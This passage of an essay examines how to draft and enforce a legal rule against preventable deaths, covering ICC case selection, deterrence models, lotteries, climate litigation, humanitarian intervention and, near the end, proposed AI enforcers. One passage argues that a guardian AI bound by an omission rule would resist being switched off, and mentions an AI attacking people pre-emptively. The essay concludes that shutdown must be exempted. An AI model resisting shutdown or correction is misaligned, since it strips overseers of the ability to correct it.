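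Such an estimate relies on a model of how the virus would have spread, and the officials had to decide without knowing what we know now. But even if they had been plainly reckless, a prior-duty rule would cover them only if a law had specified when to close the city, and a rescue statute would not apply at all. The original *Osman* wording requires identifiable victims, and nobody could have named them. An epidemic is also not one of the four harms on the UN's list.

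According to Sabasteanski, American judges drew the line where they did for practical reasons, fearing endless lawsuits if the government had to answer for every failure that contributed to a harm. They have still allowed some claims, usually when they could connect the omission with something officials had done, or when an earlier statute had limited officials' discretion. She proposes widening these exceptions and argues that the existing ones have not led to a flood of cases. A drafter could widen a harm rule in the same way, adding one class of omission at a time and counting the new violators before adding another.

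The harm done by excusing people also depends on what enforcement against them would have achieved. A narrow rule may excuse 60 million millionaires, but the agency could have saved at most 120,000 lives a year by pursuing them. That is a terrible loss, though far smaller than the number of excused violators suggests. The agency can offset some of it by assigning the same staff to people the rule still covers, such as ministers whose decisions affect thousands of children.

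A stronger objection is that the drafter has only moved the arbitrary choice from enforcement into the definition of a breach. When the enforcer in the town secretly pursued landlords, residents could complain that nothing in the rule mentioned landlords. If the drafter writes a rule that applies only to landlords, the same people are penalized as before. She can hide a view about what people owe inside a default baseline in much the same way.

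Even so, landlords are better off under the written rule. They know it applies to them, so they can comply or sell their buildings. They can also ask the drafter why tenants and shopkeepers are exempt, whereas under the secret criterion they had nobody to ask. Targeting one newspaper owner will also be harder for a drafter, who writes for a whole class before the year's deaths have happened, than for a prosecutor who already has the owner's name on file.

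None of this helps if she writes the limits so loosely that officials have to fill them in. Phillips, in *The Codification Enterprise*, quotes Macaulay's warning that a legislature "resigns the power of making laws to the Courts of Justice" to the extent that it uses vague expressions. Macaulay's own limit on omissions is fairly precise, because a lawyer can look up whether a jailer must feed a prisoner. "Reasonable assistance" and "disproportionate burden" are much looser, so they return much of the choice to whoever applies them. Feinberg was content to leave that choice to juries. A jury can at least hear both sides, though only in the cases that a prosecutor chooses to bring.

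People can also have advance notice of a rule without consenting to it, and a clear rule can still reflect only the interests of the people who wrote it. As Phillips points out, the British imposed Macaulay's code on India with hardly any regard for what its people wanted, and no Indians served on the commissions that prepared such laws before independence. The governments that settled the list of four harms in 2005 knew it might be used against them, which gave them good reason to leave out neglect. If comfortable voters set the ceiling on what a household owes, they will probably set it low, and the children who die as a result have no vote.

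An enforcer with full discretion does not give those children a vote either. Its choice of targets may happen to protect a few of them, but they can't predict or demand that protection. Someone acting for them can at least challenge a written limit. The drafter can make this easier by giving her reason for each exclusion and setting a date to review it. Under Ban's 2009 report, the list of four harms applied "until Member States decide otherwise", so a government that thinks the Myanmar case was wrongly excluded knows which words it would have to change.

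## Keeping the broad rule and fixing the choice of targets in advance

A drafter who finds all these exclusions unacceptable can leave the rule broad and restrict the enforcer instead. Before opening its first case, the enforcer would commit to a method of choosing targets. It could start with the most serious breaches, publish the order in which it will punish people, draw lots, or wait for someone who was harmed to complain. The household and the government would both still be breaking the rule, but the enforcer could no longer choose between them as it pleased.

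### Starting with the gravest breaches

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its prosecutor can take on only a few of the cases in the court's jurisdiction. In *The Gatekeeper of the ICC*, Bådagård and Klamberg (2018) explain that the legal criteria for choosing cases are open enough to leave the prosecutor considerable discretion. To guide that discretion, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor (2016) published a policy on selecting cases. The criminal lawyer Kai Ambos reprints and criticizes the policy in *Introductory Note to Office of the Prosecutor*.

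The main criterion is gravity, which the prosecutor judges by the scale and nature of the crimes, how the perpetrators committed them, and the crimes' effect on the community. She also considers how responsible each suspect was and which charges would best represent what the victims suffered. She then decides which of the selected cases to bring first, considering, among other things, the evidence, how much governments are likely to cooperate, and the chance of an arrest.

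The policy gives these considerations no fixed weights. Suppose an enforcer applied it to three governments that let people die. One neglected its hospitals, and 5,000 people died. Another withheld medicine from a minority it despised, and 1,000 died. The third cut its vaccine budget, and 300 children died. The enforcer could justify starting with the first government because its harm was the largest in scale, the second because it was the cruelest, or the third because the policy calls for particular attention to crimes against children.

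Outsiders would also find it hard to check the choice of targets. The prosecutor keeps her list of potential cases confidential, and she promises no explanation for choosing a suspect until he has been arrested or has voluntarily appeared in court. This secrecy makes sense, since a suspect who saw his name there might flee or destroy evidence. But it also hides the cases she passed over, which an auditor would most need to see. The policy creates no legal rights, and her office can revise it.

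Critics have long accused the Court of singling out weak states, especially African ones. Until January 2016, when the Court allowed an investigation in Georgia, all its investigations concerned African countries. Ambos thinks there were legal and factual reasons for this, but that the appearance of bias still harmed the Court. Several African governments had asked the prosecutor to investigate crimes in their own countries, and the UN Security Council had referred Darfur and Libya. A powerful country with a Security Council veto can keep most crimes on its own territory beyond the prosecutor's reach by staying out of the Court and vetoing referrals.

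The 2016 policy could not have corrected this imbalance, because it covers how the prosecutor chooses cases within a conflict already under investigation. A separate policy covers which conflicts to investigate.

Afghanistan was a better test. The Court had authorized an investigation that covered the Taliban, Afghan government forces and American personnel accused of torture. In September 2021 a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State and give everything else a lower priority. He cited his limited resources and the gravity, scale and continuing nature of those groups' crimes. The policy allows all these reasons, and they may have been his real ones. But a year earlier the United States had imposed sanctions on his predecessor over the investigation. Anyone who suspected him of avoiding a powerful opponent could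 not have used the policy to show it, because the policy allowed him either to pursue the Americans or to give them a lower priority.

The Court has since issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu, so its prosecutors do not pursue only the leaders of weak states. The published criteria may have helped them resist pressure, but nobody can tell from the criteria alone. Ambos doubts that any abstract list could determine such decisions. He thinks the order of cases depends mostly on practical considerations, and that a case the prosecutor keeps postponing is in effect dropped. He still supports publishing the criteria because doing so helps explain the choices.

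Ranking by gravity would at least put the minister who cut the vaccine budget ahead of the household. But the drafter has to decide whether to count total deaths or deaths per person. A small cut in a country of a billion people may rank above abolishing the entire vaccine program in a country of one million if the drafter counts total deaths. Ranking by gravity also gives no way to choose among the 1,000 households that threw away the same letter, since their breaches are equally grave.

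### Publishing the order of punishment

The ICC prosecutor hides her list because she wants arrests, but an enforcer that wants compliance may do better to publish its list. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, and the economist Beau Kilmer use a model to explain why in *The dynamics of deterrence* (2009). They start from the fact that punishment is scarce and costly, so a good strategy deters people while punishing as few of them as possible.

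Suppose there are ten violators. Complying costs each of them 3 each period, and the enforcer can impose one penalty of 10 each period. If all ten violate and the enforcer picks one at random, each faces an expected penalty of 1. That is less than the cost of complying, so they all keep violating.

People do better by complying only when three or fewer people violate, since each violator then faces an expected penalty of at least 3.33. Like the agency that fined millionaires, this enforcer could use random punishment to keep people complying once most of them did, but not to get them to start.

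Now suppose the enforcer numbers the ten people and announces that it will punish the violator with the lowest number. Number one faces a certain penalty of 10 if she violates, so she complies at a cost of 3. Number two can predict this and see that he would be the one punished if he violated, so he complies too. The same reasoning applies to numbers three through ten. The enforcer can still punish only one person, but it never has to, because nobody violates.

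Kleiman explained the idea with two people in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), and wrote that in theory it extends to any number. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (2024) similarly argues that a lobby that can punish only one policymaker can silence a whole group by threatening to punish them in the order they speak out, because nobody wants to speak first. That version needs no list of names, but it would not help with preventable deaths, because nearly everyone is already in breach, so there is no first violator to punish.

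A long list works only if each person is confident that everyone ahead of him will comply. Suppose each of the ten people has a one in five chance of failing to comply by mistake, and nobody can see what the others do. Number seven faces the penalty only if all six people ahead of him comply, which has about a 26 per cent chance. His expected penalty is 2.6, so he violates, and so does everyone after him. If the chance of a mistake were only one in twenty, all ten would try to comply.

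An enforcer can reduce this problem by working in stages. In *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman (2005) recommends concentrating on a few offenders or places, telling the people there exactly what will happen if they continue, and moving on once violations fall. He expects this to work better than "equal-opportunity" enforcement, which spreads effort evenly over all violations, so that each offender is less likely to be punished when many others offend. In computer simulations summarized in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), concentrating penalties tipped a group into compliance with less punishment than applying them at random, especially after warnings.

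Waiting to punish can make the numbers problem worse. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models a government that chooses when to punish a growing protest. The government has reason to wait as long as punishment would still deter people. If activists can't see clearly how many others have joined, it may wait even longer in order to hide the protest's size, and the protest can grow until punishment no longer deters anyone. An enforcer of a rule about preventable deaths would start at that point, with millions of people already breaking it.

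Kleiman cites as examples Hawaii's HOPE probation program and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point, North Carolina. HOPE judges warned probationers that every failed drug test would lead to a short, immediate jail stay. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Lattimore and colleagues (2016) tested it at sites in four other states and found no overall reduction in new arrests.

### When compliance has no end

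Both programs told people exactly what to do to avoid punishment. A dealer in High Point could stop selling drugs, and the police could turn to someone else. The published order depends on this too, because number two is at risk only once number one has complied.

If a rule counts each preventable death separately, number one can never fully comply. Suppose she can pay for two rescues at a cost of 3 each, and ten people need rescuing. If she rescues nobody, the enforcer fines her 10. If she rescues two people, she spends 6 but is still in breach over the other eight, so the enforcer still fines her 10, for a total loss of 16. She therefore rescues nobody. Number two can see that the enforcer will fine only her again next period, so he has no reason to comply, and neither do the eight people after him. All ten violate the rule, as they did under random enforcement, but the enforcer now fines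 the same woman every period.

Requiring each person only to save as many people as they can makes compliance possible but may not help much. If the first person in the order would have to spend 30 to comply, she will prefer a fine of 10. The order works only if each person can comply fully for less than the penalty.

The enforcer could supply the missing end point by promising to leave anyone who has paid for two rescues alone for a year. Number one would then spend 6 to avoid losing 10, and the enforcer could move on to number two. But this promise is the annual cap that the drafter declined to write into the rule. The rule's text would stay broad, but the enforcer would apply it only up to the cap. A later official could also withdraw the promise, much as the ICC prosecutor can revise her policy. Someone who had paid for two rescues every year would then be in breach for every other rescue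 they could have paid for. If the enforcer needs a cap to make people comply, the drafter should write it into the rule, where people can rely on it.

The enforcer also needs a reason for the order. In the model any order works, so a minister could put the newspaper owner first. As long as everyone complied, the owner would pay no more than anybody else. But if people further down the list stopped believing the threat, only the owner and a few others near the top would have to pay.

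In the 1990s, Boston police chose which gangs to target first based on the gangs' violence. They directed what *Channeling Police Discretion* calls "the full force of the overbroad criminal law" at problem gangs, for example by strictly enforcing parole conditions and outstanding warrants. This resembled the practice Robert Jackson warned against, choosing people first and then looking for offences. *Channeling Police Discretion* nevertheless defends such programs as a way to direct police discretion. They are easiest to defend if the police announce the real reason and leave a gang alone when the shooting stops. The police are then in effect enforcing a rule against shooting, which is much narrower than the laws they are using.

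### Drawing lots

In the clinic example, the enforcer has no reason to pursue one of the 1,000 households before another. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that people with equal claims to something should get equal shares of it. If it can't be divided, a lottery can at least give them equal chances. The households have equally weak claims to escape enforcement, and the enforcer has to act against one of them, so it can treat their claims alike by drawing lots.

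A lottery also takes the choice away from officials. If they hold the draw in public, the newspaper owner has the same chance of being picked as anyone else, and he does not have to prove a prosecutor's motive. But the officials still have to put the right names in and mix them properly. In the American draft lottery of December 1969, officials drew capsules containing birth dates to decide which young men the army would call up first, but they had mixed the capsules badly, so men born late in the year tended to get early numbers.

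An equal lottery ignores how many lives each target could save. Add the minister to the 1,000 households, and suppose the enforcer can constrain only one of the 1,001. Constraining the minister would save 300 children, while constraining a household would save one patient. An equal lottery would save 1.3 lives on average. If the enforcer weighted each violator's chance by the lives at stake, the minister would have a 23 per cent chance of being picked, and the lottery would save about 70 lives on average, compared with 300 if the enforcer simply picked the minister.

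The minister has little reason to complain that this is unfair, since he has done more harm than any household and knew more about it. Even if he were no guiltier than the households, the children also have claims, and Broome accepted that other considerations can outweigh fairness. The enforcer should therefore use a lottery only among violators who are roughly equal in guilt and in the number of lives they could save, and would need to decide in advance what counts as roughly equal.

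Drawing lots after people have broken the rule also deters poorly, because each of the ten violators still faces an expected penalty of 1, which was too low to stop any of them. The enforcer can avoid this by drawing lots at the start of the year and publishing the order in which people will be punished. Everyone has an equal chance of being first, and once the order is public, the threat works as it does in Kleiman and Kilmer's model. The rule still needs a cap, or the person drawn first will receive every penalty that year.

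### Letting claimants choose

An enforcer can also avoid choosing targets by acting only on complaints. In climate law, for example, almost every state may be in breach, and claimants decide whom to accuse.

On July 23, 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' highest court, gave its opinion on states' climate duties, following a campaign that Pacific island students had started and Vanuatu's government had taken up. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), the judges held that a state may commit an internationally wrongful act by failing to take appropriate action to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, including those from producing and consuming fossil fuels, licensing exploration and paying subsidies. IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* reports that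 the duty to take ambitious measures applies to all states, particularly the largest emitters.

The duty has a limit of sorts, because states must make their best efforts to carry out their national climate plans, and a government that does so complies even if the climate keeps warming. The judges also found duties outside the climate treaties, so a government that leaves the Paris Agreement, as the United States has, still has some duties.

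The opinion was unanimous, but Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) points out that it is not binding. It matters in practice because others can now cite it when they argue that a government's inaction breaks the law. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* explains that a state seeking reparations must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its injury, though the standard is flexible enough to allow for harm with many sources. For some climate duties, an uninjured state may also demand that another state stop its breach, but it may not claim reparations for itself.

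Claimants therefore have many possible defendants but can sue only those within a court's jurisdiction, and the states that are easiest to sue are often the ones most willing to submit to judges. The ICJ can hear a binding case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction in some form. Neither China nor the United States, the two largest emitters, has accepted it in general.

The best-known climate judgment against a state is against Switzerland, which produces about a thousandth of the world's emissions. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women argued that their government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The European Court of Human Rights found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had not set a national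 limit on emissions through a carbon budget or similar measure. The judges rejected the argument that one small country's emissions make no difference, and did not require proof that stronger Swiss action would have prevented the harm.

The judges also restricted who could complain. They let the association sue but rejected the claims of four individual members, who had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. On the same day, they dismissed a case in which six young people from Portugal had tried to avoid singling out one violator by suing 33 states at once. The claims against the other 32 states failed because the applicants were outside those states' jurisdiction, and the claim against Portugal failed because they had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

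The judgment has had limited effect in Switzerland so far. In June 2024 the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough, and the government largely agreed that August. The committee of European governments that supervises compliance asked for more information in March 2025. In October 2025 the Court ruled in Norway's favour on another complaint, about oil exploration licences in the Barents Sea, but held that governments must properly assess a project's effect on the climate before they approve it.

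Under a rule about preventable deaths, a mother in northern Nigeria whose daughter died of malaria could in principle accuse any of 2.2 billion people. She would sensibly choose someone with money, in a country whose courts would hear her case, but to the defendant her choice may look as arbitrary as a prosecutor's. Claimants also have no duty to be impartial. A rival of the newspaper owner could pay the mother's lawyers to sue him, or a minister could arrange it without leaving a government record.

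When several people are responsible for the same loss, the law offers a partial remedy by letting a defendant who has paid the claimant recover shares from the others. This would spread the cost among a few companies that had kept a drug expensive, but a household that had paid $4,500 could hardly collect a tiny fraction of a cent from each of the other 2.2 billion. Complaints also miss many of the worst cases. The parents of a child who died for lack of vaccines may never hear about the budget cut, and they are less likely to find a lawyer than an association of Swiss pensioners is.

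### Is inconsistent help better than none?

States with armies are the enforcers most likely to reject all four methods. They decide crisis by crisis whether to rescue a population from its own government, and critics call them hypocrites for acting in one country and not another. Chris Brown, a British scholar of international relations, defended this inconsistency first in *Selective humanitarianism* (2003) and again in Duck of Minerva's *Theses on Consistency and Intervention* (2011), soon after Western states began bombing Libya to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces.

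In the 2011 essay, Brown argues that states able to intervene cannot do so everywhere, and that they have no algorithm for deciding which crises deserve attention. He concludes that "the only consistent approach to intervention is 'don't intervene'." But he also holds that those who stand by during a massacre they could have stopped share responsibility for it. He accepts mixed motives as well. Western states had more reason to act in Libya than in Côte d'Ivoire partly because Libya has more oil and is closer to Europe, and he considers these reasons legitimate as long as they support the wish to prevent a massacre.

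Brown is right that no formula can make every such decision, but non-intervention is not the only consistent policy. A coalition that can act in only one country a year can still be consistent by treating similar cases alike. For example, it could always go first to the country where it expects to save the most lives, or draw lots among equally urgent crises.

Crossley (2020), in *Consistency, Protection, Responsibility*, reviews and rejects the main defences of selective intervention. One defence treats intervention as charity, which states may give wherever they like. Crossley cites the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer's reply that nobody makes this argument about the police. The police cannot enforce every law, but that doesn't entitle them to enforce the law only when they feel like it. Crossley accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since no world government assigns policing duties to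 states, but insists that states should still use their limited resources where people need them most.

Another defence is that rules encourage officials to treat different crises alike, when good judgment would consider the details. Crossley replies that rules make it possible to hold officials to account, which matters because officials may be biased or inexperienced and the people affected may not trust their judgment. A further worry is that rebels will provoke massacres if they can count on foreign troops to rescue them. Crossley doubts that this happens often, and thinks it would matter less if states also used diplomacy, aid and other measures short of war.

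Selectivity can be evidence of bad faith. If a coalition attacks its enemies for starving civilians and sells weapons to allies that do the same, concern for civilians is probably not its main reason for attacking. A single case is weak evidence, because the coalition may have spared an ally with nuclear weapons for fear of starting a larger war, but a long record of sparing friends is harder to explain without bad faith.

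The coalition's motives affect what it does after a rescue, even if the people it rescues may not care why it came. The Libyan intervention began with the protection of civilians and ended with Gaddafi's overthrow. Russia and China, which had abstained when the Security Council authorized it, later vetoed resolutions on Syria, and Russian officials cited Libya as a reason for distrust. Both countries had other reasons to protect the Syrian government, so Libya may have been partly an excuse. But an intervener that appears to misuse a humanitarian mandate makes the next one easier to block, and people in the next crisis may suffer as a result.

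Crossley argues that inconsistent practice protects fewer people than consistent practice would, and that this is enough to make a principled defence of inconsistency untenable. This doesn't answer Brown, who is comparing inconsistent help with no help. Suppose three massacres are about to kill 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 people, and a coalition can stop only one. If it picks the smallest because the country has oil, it does better than nothing, as Brown's argument implies, because it saves 2,000 people. But it still chooses badly, as Crossley's argument implies, because stopping the largest would have saved 48,000 more.

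Limited resources can still justify some selectivity. In *A Modest Defence of Somewhat Selective Outrage*, Piovarchy and Siskind argue that people with limited means of enforcing norms may do well to prioritize established or widely recognized ones. By that reasoning, an enforcer could start with the nurse who withheld the antidote, whose wrong nearly everyone recognizes, before turning to households and their savings. Their argument supports choosing which norm to enforce, but not enforcing the same norm only against enemies.

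Helping inconsistently is also easier to defend than using force inconsistently. Someone who gives money to one charity and not another harms nobody, whereas a coalition that blocks trade with one government and not its neighbors harms people in that country. Suppose a rival and an ally of the coalition both cut their vaccine budgets, and 300 children in each country will die as a result. If a threat alone makes the rival restore its budget, the threat saves 300 children, and it would be perverse to let them die for the sake of even-handedness. If the coalition has to carry out the threat, the sanctions may kill more children than they save. Either way, the coalition can still send vaccines to the ally's children.

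## Giving the rule to an AI enforcer

States help inconsistently, partly because they have too few troops and pursue their own interests. Some writers have proposed giving part of the job to a guardian AI, a system with the power to stop certain harms worldwide and a mandate to do only that. Nobody has built one, but the proposals are useful for testing a rule about preventable deaths, because a guardian AI might be able to reach every violator and its designers would have to decide in advance much of what a prosecutor decides case by case.

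### What a night watchman would stop

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 post by an AI alignment researcher, proposes that leading powers such as the United States and China jointly build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to keep the peace between countries. An ASI is an AI system far more capable than people. The post takes its name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The system would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, for example, the system would warn Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the system would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

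This rule mostly prohibits acts, so a government that keeps its army at home and doesn't build a rival superintelligence has little to fear, and only a few governments are preparing an invasion at any one time. But the system would also block premature claims to outer space, dictatorships that AI has made permanent, and underhanded bargaining such as extortion. It is much harder to distinguish extortion from hard bargaining than to detect tanks near a border.

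According to the post, the powers would settle foreseeable disputes before building the system, though they might have to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China to agree. For later disputes, a panel of people or AI systems could interpret the mandate, as courts interpret statutes. The system could also predict what a particular panel would decide, or work out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their power. That last method would be a bad way to decide what others owe hungry people, who have hardly any bargaining power.

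Any of these methods would have to settle many disputed cases, because starting violence is hard to define. If Chinese police land in Taiwan to make arrests, they may be invading or enforcing what their government regards as domestic law. If a persecuted region tries to secede, each side may say the other broke the peace. A panel can rule on such cases, but then it decides much of what the drafters wanted the mandate to decide.

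*A path to human autonomy*, an essay about surviving advanced AI and biotechnology, calls for global enforcement against a narrower set of threats, namely runaway self-replicating weapons and self-improving AI. Such a ban is much easier to write than a duty to keep the peace, because an inspector can identify a banned virus without working out who started a war. The essay does not resolve who should control the enforcer. It jokingly suggests Switzerland, then adds that power might corrupt Swiss officials too.

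Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to space colonies, each with its own AI watchman enforcing a short universal code. It warns that a code too broad and too hard to change could stop moral progress, while one too minimal would let people get around its wording. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees the watchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

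### Adding withheld food and medicine

Suppose the drafter adds deaths from withheld food or medicine to the night watchman's mandate. She has good reason to, because a siege can kill as many people as a bombardment, and an aggressor can switch to starvation if the system stops only bombardment.

But "withheld" covers two kinds of conduct. An army that turns back food convoys, or a junta that refuses to let relief workers in, blocks help that someone else is trying to deliver, and the drafter can prohibit this with a rule about acts. A country that keeps its surplus during its neighbor's famine, a firm that charges more for a drug than patients can pay, and a household that keeps its savings are only keeping what they own. If the mandate covers them too, the number of violators rises from a few armies and governments to at least 2.2 billion adults.

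Enforcing the rule against omissions would also require different methods. The system can stop an invasion by destroying tanks, but it can't get medicine to a clinic by destroying anything. It would have to seize the medicine, take money from someone, or dictate a health budget. To find out who could have helped, it would have to monitor savings and prices as well as troop movements and laboratories. Its warnings would also be less effective, because while Russia knows how to comply with a warning not to invade Poland, a household warned to stop letting people die wouldn't know how much it had to do unless someone told it.

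The most serious difficulty is getting the powers to agree. According to the post, they would accept a night watchman because they all gain from peace. A government that expects the system to rewrite its budget or cancel its patents will refuse, or demand an exemption like the one for Taiwan. Once each power had its exemption, the clause would bind only countries too weak to get one. If food and medicine are added, the system might therefore lose the consent it needs to stop massacres.

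A better clause would forbid anyone to block food or medicine that others are trying to deliver to civilians. It would have covered Myanmar's generals in 2008, who kept relief ships waiting offshore. It would not protect the dry country in Luban's example, because that country's neighbor only kept its own food and blocked no one else's. The powers could still help the dry country through aid or an agreed tax, but the country could not demand help from the night watchman.

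### What greater capacity would solve

An AI enforcer that could handle every case would avoid several of the worst problems of selective enforcement. The agency with 60,000 cases a year needed a fine of more than $9 million to make it cheaper for a millionaire to pay for two rescues than to risk the fine. An enforcer that reached all 60 million millionaires would need a fine only slightly above $9,000, the cost of the two rescues. It could treat the newspaper owner like everyone else with as much money. It could also collect an equal share from each of the 1,000 households that threw away the same letter, instead of choosing one to pay for the clinic.

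An AI enforcer with unlimited capacity could collect far more money than necessary, because most preventable deaths have many more potential rescuers than are needed. If it made each of the 2.2 billion adults pay for one rescue, it would collect roughly 580 times the required amount. It therefore has to limit what it collects and decide who pays. It could set equal shares or shares that rise with wealth, but the rule about preventable deaths doesn't specify either.

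The enforcer would also have to choose whom to deal with first. At a million cases a day, it would take six years to get through 2.2 billion people, and children would die in the meantime. Starting with ministers who control vaccine budgets would save more of them than going alphabetically. The unfairness to the people dealt with first matters less if the enforcer eventually reaches everyone.

An AI system's greater capacity to enforce the rule doesn't determine the right remedy either. Blocking trade with a country that cut its vaccine budget may kill more children than the cut did. A more capable enforcer could make that mistake in fifty countries at once, whereas a human coalition can manage only a few sets of sanctions at a time.

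The threshold for the smallest effect that counts matters much more when an AI enforces the rule. Under a ceiling of 1 per cent of wealth, lowering the threshold from one expected death to a hundredth of a death adds more than two billion violators. Hardly any of them would notice under a human agency, which would still reach only 60,000 people a year, but an AI enforcer would bill them all. Drafters of ordinary laws can often write too broadly because they expect officials to let most people off, and an enforcer that lets nobody off would remove that protection.

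An AI enforcer could be designed to let some violators off. Forethought suggests that its watchmen could enforce different parts of their code with different strictness. A few tax evaders do little damage, but even one successful attempt to destroy the universe would be unacceptable. A drafter could similarly tell an AI enforcer to ignore small failures to give but to act whenever someone blocks a food convoy. The drafter would still be choosing which violators to leave alone, but publicly and before anyone had broken the rule.

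### Fifty-two ways to enforce a speed limit

An older experiment shows that enforcing even a simple rule can require many such choices. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and three academics from the West Point military academy asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The programmers had sensor readings of a car's speed during an hour-long commute and data on the speed limits along the route. Working separately, each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

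Some of the spread came from the instructions. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and gave others a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The programmers also had to decide things the speed limit left open, such as whether to tolerate a small excess and whether to count consecutive readings above the limit as one offence or many. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a driver who speeds for ten minutes has committed either one offence or 600, depending on how the programmer counts. A police officer with a speed gun rarely faces this problem, because she takes one reading and writes one ticket.

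The same ambiguity is more serious in a rule about preventable deaths, because if the programmer counts each death separately, a household that has given everything away is still breaking the rule. A drafter who doesn't specify how to count deaths lets the programmer decide whether anyone can obey the rule.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all of them said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. In the recorded commute, the car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with cruise control set to the limit, so a strict program would have fined a driver who was trying to obey.

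The programmers were students with no legal training, and they used data from a single commute. Better programmers would make fewer mistakes, but they couldn't determine how many offences a driver had committed through skill alone. The researchers recommended that someone with the authority to make rules write the specification, and that the code be open to inspection.

Adding lawyers to the team doesn't reliably fix the problem. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) observed fifteen teams turning a bankruptcy statute into software. Six of the teams included legal experts, but even those mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and applied overly harsh standards.

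### Putting numbers on harm

A drafter might try to avoid these gaps by giving the AI system a goal instead of a list of offences. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from 1942, is close to this. It forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm", so it covers omissions as well as acts. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines a robot police officer watching a hitman aim at a victim. If the only way to save the victim is to shoot the hitman, the robot breaks the First Law whether or not it shoots.

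Hibbard's solution is to give each outcome a value and have the robot choose the action with the highest expected value. His numbers are equivalent to scoring each person 1 if unhurt, 0.5 if wounded and 0 if dead, then giving the victim's score a weight of 0.8 and the hitman's a weight of 0.2. If the robot shoots, the victim's expected score is 0.905 and the hitman's is 0.2. If it holds its fire, the victim's is 0.2 and the hitman's is 1. The robot therefore compares

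shoot: 0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.764

hold fire: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36

and shoots. But if the two people had equal weights, the totals would be about 0.55 for shooting and 0.60 for holding fire, and the robot would let the hitman kill the victim. The calculation favors shooting because Hibbard has already decided that the hitman's life counts for a quarter as much. Most people would agree with him about a hitman. They would agree far less about the right weight for a minister who cut a vaccine budget or a household that kept its savings, and a table of numbers would make the disagreement harder to see.

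Hibbard also imagines a chief executive telling an AI system to maximize profits without harming anyone. The system asks whether it may drive hard bargains, and adds that too much generosity would bankrupt the company and harm its shareholders. The firm with the expensive drug could raise the same point, since a price every patient could afford might leave it unable to develop the next drug.

Uncertainty causes a further problem. The philosopher D'Alessandro (2024) points out in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that nearly every action carries some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI system forbidden to take any such chance could hardly do anything. Allowing actions below a risk threshold helps, but any particular threshold is arbitrary. A threshold also gives the system no way to choose when every option exceeds it, even if one might kill a thousand people and another might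 kill everyone.

If the rule covers only acts, a system in that position can at least comply by doing nothing. D'Alessandro discusses an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that people who think causing harm is much worse than allowing it ought to do as little as possible. They argue that almost any action affects who is born later and so helps cause whatever harms those future people suffer. A rule that also covers omissions removes this option, because the system breaks it by acting if its action kills someone and by doing nothing if it could have saved someone.

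Suppose a guardian AI prevents 1,000 deaths a day and its owners want to switch it off. If it lets them, it fails to prevent those deaths, so a rule that counts omissions requires it to resist. The owners may have found a fault in its judgment, but a system with faulty judgment may not believe them. D'Alessandro describes a related danger, in which an AI system attacks people now to stop them from making it do something forbidden later. A drafter who gives such a rule to an AI system therefore has to exempt shutdown and correction, even though people will sometimes die as a result.

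### How language models use discretion

Developers train today's language models partly on judgments about which of two answers is better, rather than programming them with a table of values. The principles involved in those judgments often conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compared such judgments with the principles that were supposed to guide them, using a language model to decide which answer each principle favored. An annotator following the principles had nothing left to decide when all the relevant ones favored the same answer, but had to use discretion when they conflicted, much as a judge does with conflicting legal principles.

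Annotators sometimes rejected an answer that the principles agreed on, and models trained on their choices developed priorities that differed from the annotators'. These results depend on the language model that interpreted the principles, which may have misread some of them. Still, they suggest that publishing an AI enforcer's principles would not be enough to show how it applies them. An auditor would need to give the enforcer cases in which principles conflict, such as saving lives and respecting property, and record which one it follows and how consistently.

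In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 moral dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would lead to a better overall result, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning that they favored inaction even when acting would have done more good.

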